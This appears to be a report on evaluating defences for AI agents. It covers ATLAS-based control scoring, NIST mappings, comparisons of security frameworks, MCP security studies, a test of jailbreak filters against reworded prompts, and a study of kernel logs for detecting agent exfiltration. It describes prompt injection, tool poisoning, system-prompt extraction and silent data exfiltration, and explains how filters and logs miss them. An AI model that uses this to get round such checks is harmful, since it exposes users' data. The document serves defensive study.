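1. An assessor inspects files such as configurations, scan results and logs, and scores each of 62 controls from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest).
2. A table written by people connects each ATLAS mitigation to these controls. Some controls are mandatory and others are alternatives to one another. The mitigation's score is the lower of its weakest mandatory control and its strongest alternative.
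3. People also divide each technique's mitigations into core and optional ones. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a feasibility level for the technique, from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker.

Suppose the mitigation for exfiltration is to limit what the assistant's tools can do. Its mandatory controls are a list of permitted recipients, which scores 2, and narrowly scoped passwords, which score 3. The alternatives are an approval screen, which scores 1, and a sandbox, which scores 2. The mitigation's score is then

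min(2, 3, max(1, 2)) = 2.

If this is the only core mitigation, and the only optional one is logging with a score of 0, the attack's feasibility is 2. Raising the logging score to 2 lowers the feasibility to 1. But if the company has no list of permitted recipients, the core mitigation scores 0 and the feasibility is 3, whatever the logging score.

This is better than averaging the controls, because good logs could offset the missing list in an average. Huang and colleagues rescored five open-source projects as if a selected group of controls had full marks. The number of techniques at the lowest feasibility rose from 2 to 9 in one project and from 0 to 9 in another. The worst techniques kept the same feasibility ratings because they depended on core controls outside the group.

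Huang and colleagues also prove that their scoring rules are consistent. For example, strengthening a control can never make an attack look easier. But the proof doesn't show that any control stops an attack. The scores come from inspecting files, so they mostly show what a company has installed.

The published rules would give a technique with no linked mitigations a feasibility of 0, the safest result, because it has no core mitigation that could be missing and no optional one that could be weak. AI Agent Tool Poisoning had no linked mitigations in May 2026, so a team using the method then would have had to score it by hand or risk recording a gap in ATLAS as strong protection.

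### Connecting the mitigations to NIST's controls

Many organisations already track their security against a general catalogue of controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). The catalogue covers both how strong a control's functions are and how much confidence people can have in them. The four standards make the same distinction, since installing a control provides the function and testing it provides the confidence.

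There seems to be no official table that links ATLAS directly to SP 800-53. The nearest equivalent is a US Department of Defense guide from July 2025, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as connecting threats derived from ATLAS to the controls in CNSSI 1253. That document applies the SP 800-53 catalogue to national security systems. For the company assistant, a team might make these connections:

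| Technique | Assistant's control | Related SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | List of permitted recipients | Boundary protection (SC-7) |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Narrow permissions | Access control (AC family) |
| Poisoned tool in the supply chain | Pinned versions and hashes | Supply chain (SR family), integrity (SI-7) |
| Indirect prompt injection | Detector | No close match |

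The last row reflects a gap that Nguyen and colleagues found in the defence guide. The guide works best for infrastructure, such as networks and server access, but they found no controls in it for instructions hidden in web content or tool descriptions. A company could therefore meet every control in such a mapping and still have little protection against injection.

Mapping one list to another also requires judgment. Shen and colleagues point out that a tool that changes after approval fits several of OWASP's agentic categories but none exactly. One assessor might record it as a supply chain problem and another as tool misuse, and they would then report gaps in different places. The team should keep the original ATLAS identifier next to each mapped control so that others can check the mapping.

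NIST plans to provide some of this guidance through overlays. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay adapts the SP 800-53 controls to a particular technology or setting, for example by adding guidance or filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST has proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents.

As of early December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, showed no published overlay for agents. Only the predictive AI overlay had an annotated outline, which NIST released for discussion in January. A supplier that claims to meet NIST's overlay for agents is therefore citing a document NIST has not published, and a company has to treat its own mapping as a judgement.

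### Sixteen frameworks compared on paper

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They gave each framework one to three points per threat and counted two or more as coverage. OWASP's agentic guidance had the highest coverage at 65.3%, compared with 52.8% for ATLAS. Only 14.5% of OWASP's scores were threes, which indicate strong coverage, so most of its lead came from partial coverage.

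The researchers also state that no framework covers the majority of any single category of threat. This can't be true under the test that gave OWASP 65.3%, because that figure is an average over nine categories, so OWASP must have reached at least 65.3% in one of them. The statement most likely uses a stricter test, such as counting only scores of three.

A score of two could be weak evidence of coverage. The US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework received a two in all 79 risk areas assessed for it, although it contains no specific technical controls. A 2023 framework from the EU's cybersecurity agency received a two in 96 areas but has no guidance on prompt injection. Much of this coverage would barely count as documented under the four standards, because a general duty to manage risk is not a specific control.

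Non-determinism and data leakage had the lowest average scores across all 16 frameworks, at 1.231 and 1.340. Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently when it gets the same request twice, so a single successful test is less reassuring. Since the lowest possible score is 1, most frameworks had nothing useful for most threats in these two categories.

The list of threats is a weak basis for precise percentages. A generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidates from a long description of how agents work, and one professional with a certification in agentic AI reviewed them. The researchers then organised the results into the 193 threats. A model asked to find dangers in every component will usually find some, so the number of threats in a category may reflect how much detail the description included about it rather than how often attacks occur. With only one reviewer, we also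 can't tell whether other experts would have kept the same threats.

The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already known for single AI models. This suits a study of groups of agents, but it excludes many of the threats the company assistant faces. The averaging also distorts the total. Injection has 7 threats and data leakage has 34, so if each category counts equally, one injection threat affects the total almost five times as much as one data leakage threat.

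So the gap of 12.5 percentage points is not a good reason to replace ATLAS with OWASP's guidance as the base for a check. The low scores for data leakage are more useful, because they suggest that a company following almost any of these frameworks will need to find its own controls to stop leaks.

### Two studies of MCP

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compared 12 defences with 23 kinds of attack on systems that use MCP. MCPSecBench had the highest coverage at 34%, or about eight kinds of attack, but it is mainly a benchmark for measuring attacks. Its developers reported that current protections succeeded less than 30% of the time on average. Three defences tied for second place with 30%. Two were general guidance, and the third, MCP-Guard, scans for malicious tool descriptions and injections.

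A system that signs messages between agents and servers can do that job well and still cover only six of the 23 attacks, so low coverage is not always a fault. The result mainly shows that a company using MCP needs several controls, and that it can't judge them by adding up their percentages, because two controls may cover the same attacks.

Leakage between servers was the least defended category. For example, an assistant might read a salary file through one MCP server, then use another to arrange a meeting and include a salary in the description. The second server's operator would receive the salary even though both servers worked correctly. Acharya and Gupta found that only enterprise guidance and zero trust, the principle of verifying every request wherever it comes from, helped with this, and only partially. Their 12 defences did not include CaMeL or FIDES, which track where data may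 go, so the finding applies more to MCP's own defences than to agent security as a whole.

Acharya and Gupta also propose a four-layer design and score its coverage at 91%, or 21 of the 23 attacks. They have not built it, and they acknowledge that the figure is theoretical. It is a documented score, so it is not comparable to an attack success rate from a test.

A November 2026 study asks how far a developer can trust each control. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, apply four questions to OWASP's separate list of ten MCP risks:

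1. Can an automated test prove that the control works?
2. Can an attacker get past it without exploiting a software bug?
3. Does it work predictably inside the server and fail only against threats from outside?
4. Can an attacker get around it by rewording or encoding text, or because the model behaves unpredictably?

The answers lead to three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Risks | Reason |
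|---|---|---|
| High | Exposed passwords and keys, excessive permissions, weak login checks | Ordinary software can enforce a fixed rule inside the server |
| Medium | Supply chain attacks, command injection, missing logs, unapproved servers | The control works inside the server, but part of the threat is outside |
| Low | Tool poisoning, injected instructions, oversharing of context | The result depends on how a model interprets text |

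The researchers checked these ratings on one company's file-transfer server, which rejected expired login tokens, as predicted. The developers tried to mark content with its source so that a model could separate data from instructions, but this failed because MCP has no way to carry or recognise the marks.

The evidence comes from this one server only, and the researchers were judging a project they had taken part in. They did not measure bypass rates. They say anyone applying the questions would reach the same ratings, but they report no test of this with independent assessors.

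The ratings are also written from the point of view of someone building a server, and a company that uses the server may have other options. For example, the company could fingerprint tool definitions. This is a fixed rule that an automated test can check, though it catches only changes made after the fingerprint is taken. The company could therefore split tool poisoning into separate lines and give them different scores.

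Krakauer and Schaad provide another reason to split entries. For attacks that fill up a model's context, they give high confidence to limiting requests to one server, medium to monitoring the total across servers, and low to limiting each server's share of the context, because MCP doesn't support it. All three controls address the same threat, so a single score for the threat wouldn't show which one the company has.

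### A perfect score that did not last

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested which controls were responsible for a good score. He built four simulated chat services: one without defences, one with a filter for known attack phrases, one with usage limits, and one with both plus a login check for tools and a scrubber for private data. A scanner then ran 17 fixed probes covering five of OWASP's ten risks for language models. The table shows how many signs of weakness it found:

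| OWASP risk | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, tested with jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

Maiorano tested the controls separately and found that the phrase filter had no effect on three of the five risks. With results for only the full set, a company might have concluded that every control worked.

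The usage limits also appear to stop jailbreaks, although they don't detect them. The scanner sent its probes so quickly from one address that the service began refusing all of them, harmless or not. A company that later raised the limit for busy customers would re-expose weaknesses it thought it had fixed.

Maiorano then tested the filter on a wider set of 60 attack prompts, plus five rewordings of each by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time he sent them slowly enough to avoid the usage limit. The filter blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5 of 100 reworded ones (5%). For attempts to reveal the system prompt, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of the 40 reworded versions.

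Most of the drop came before any rewording. The filter had eliminated every jailbreak finding from the fixed probes, but it missed 80% of the jailbreaks in the wider set. These samples are small, so the true share of original jailbreaks the filter blocks could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The rewording wasn't adaptive, since Gemini wrote all its versions in advance and got no feedback on which had failed.

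The full set of defences and the filter alone each blocked 10% of the original prompts and 2% of the reworded ones. The additional controls did not raise these rates because they protect the list of tools and edit answers but do not block prompts. In an earlier, faster run, the usage limit made the full set appear to block 98% to 100% of prompts.

Maiorano concludes that usage limits resist rewording, but his experiment doesn't show this, because once he slowed the test down, the limits blocked none of the prompts in either form. The conclusion is still plausible, since a limit on the number of requests doesn't depend on their wording.

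Most of the tests also used simple programs that imitate a chat service. Block rates were the same with a real Gemini model behind the defences, but that test counted only a fixed refusal phrase and certain error codes as blocks, so it may have missed refusals with other wording.

The company can copy the method without relying on the exact numbers. It would run its known attacks with all controls off, then with each control on alone, then with all of them on, slowly enough to stay below any usage limit. A technique meets the third standard only if the control listed beside it stopped the attacks.

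### What runtime logs can't see

Detection controls depend on what the company records. Most agent logs contain the user's request, the list of tools, the tool calls and the model's answers. If a tool secretly reads a password file while doing its normal job, none of these will show it.

The operating system can provide more evidence. Programs open files, start other programs and connect to networks through requests to its core, the kernel, and monitoring software can record these requests. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded both kinds of log in 4,047 agent sessions, which included tampered tools, planted instructions in files and web pages, and poisoned memory.

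The researchers gave ten detectors the agent's log, the kernel's log or both. The scores below are averages over the ten. A score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen malicious session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Agent's log | Kernel's log | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exfiltration through a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
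| Poisoning of audit logs | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Direct reading of passwords | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Injection through retrieved references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first attack, a tool reads a password and writes it to a log file. Neither action appears in the conversation, so detectors given only the agent's log did little better than guessing. A company with such a detector could truthfully mark exfiltration monitoring as installed and still miss this attack nearly every time.

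Injection through retrieved references, by contrast, changes what the model reads and writes but has little effect on how the computer opens files and makes connections. The kernel's log is therefore useful alongside the agent's log but is a poor replacement for it.

These scores are for kinds of attack that the detectors had seen examples of. For kinds they had not seen, seven of the ten still did best with both logs, and the other three did best with the kernel's log alone. Standard detection rules are not enough, since the default rules of Falco, a common server monitoring tool, scored only 0.57.

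King and colleagues tested detection after a session had ended, when data may already have been stolen. They did not let attackers adapt to the detectors. The audit-log result rests on only 11 malicious sessions. The company can record kernel activity only on computers it controls, so it could not record it on an MCP server run by a supplier.

Even a kernel log on the right computer may not show data leaving through a permitted route. When postmark-mcp blind-copied emails to its developer, it probably sent the extra address in the same encrypted request as the rest of the message. If so, the kernel would have recorded an ordinary connection to the usual mail service.

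The study can't show how many attacks go undetected in both logs, because the researchers labelled a session as malicious only if the attack left an expected sign in at least one of them. A poisoned passage with a false account number might leave no such sign, since the assistant retrieves a document and answers a question as usual. If logging is the only control listed for false passages, the check should therefore mark them as uncovered.
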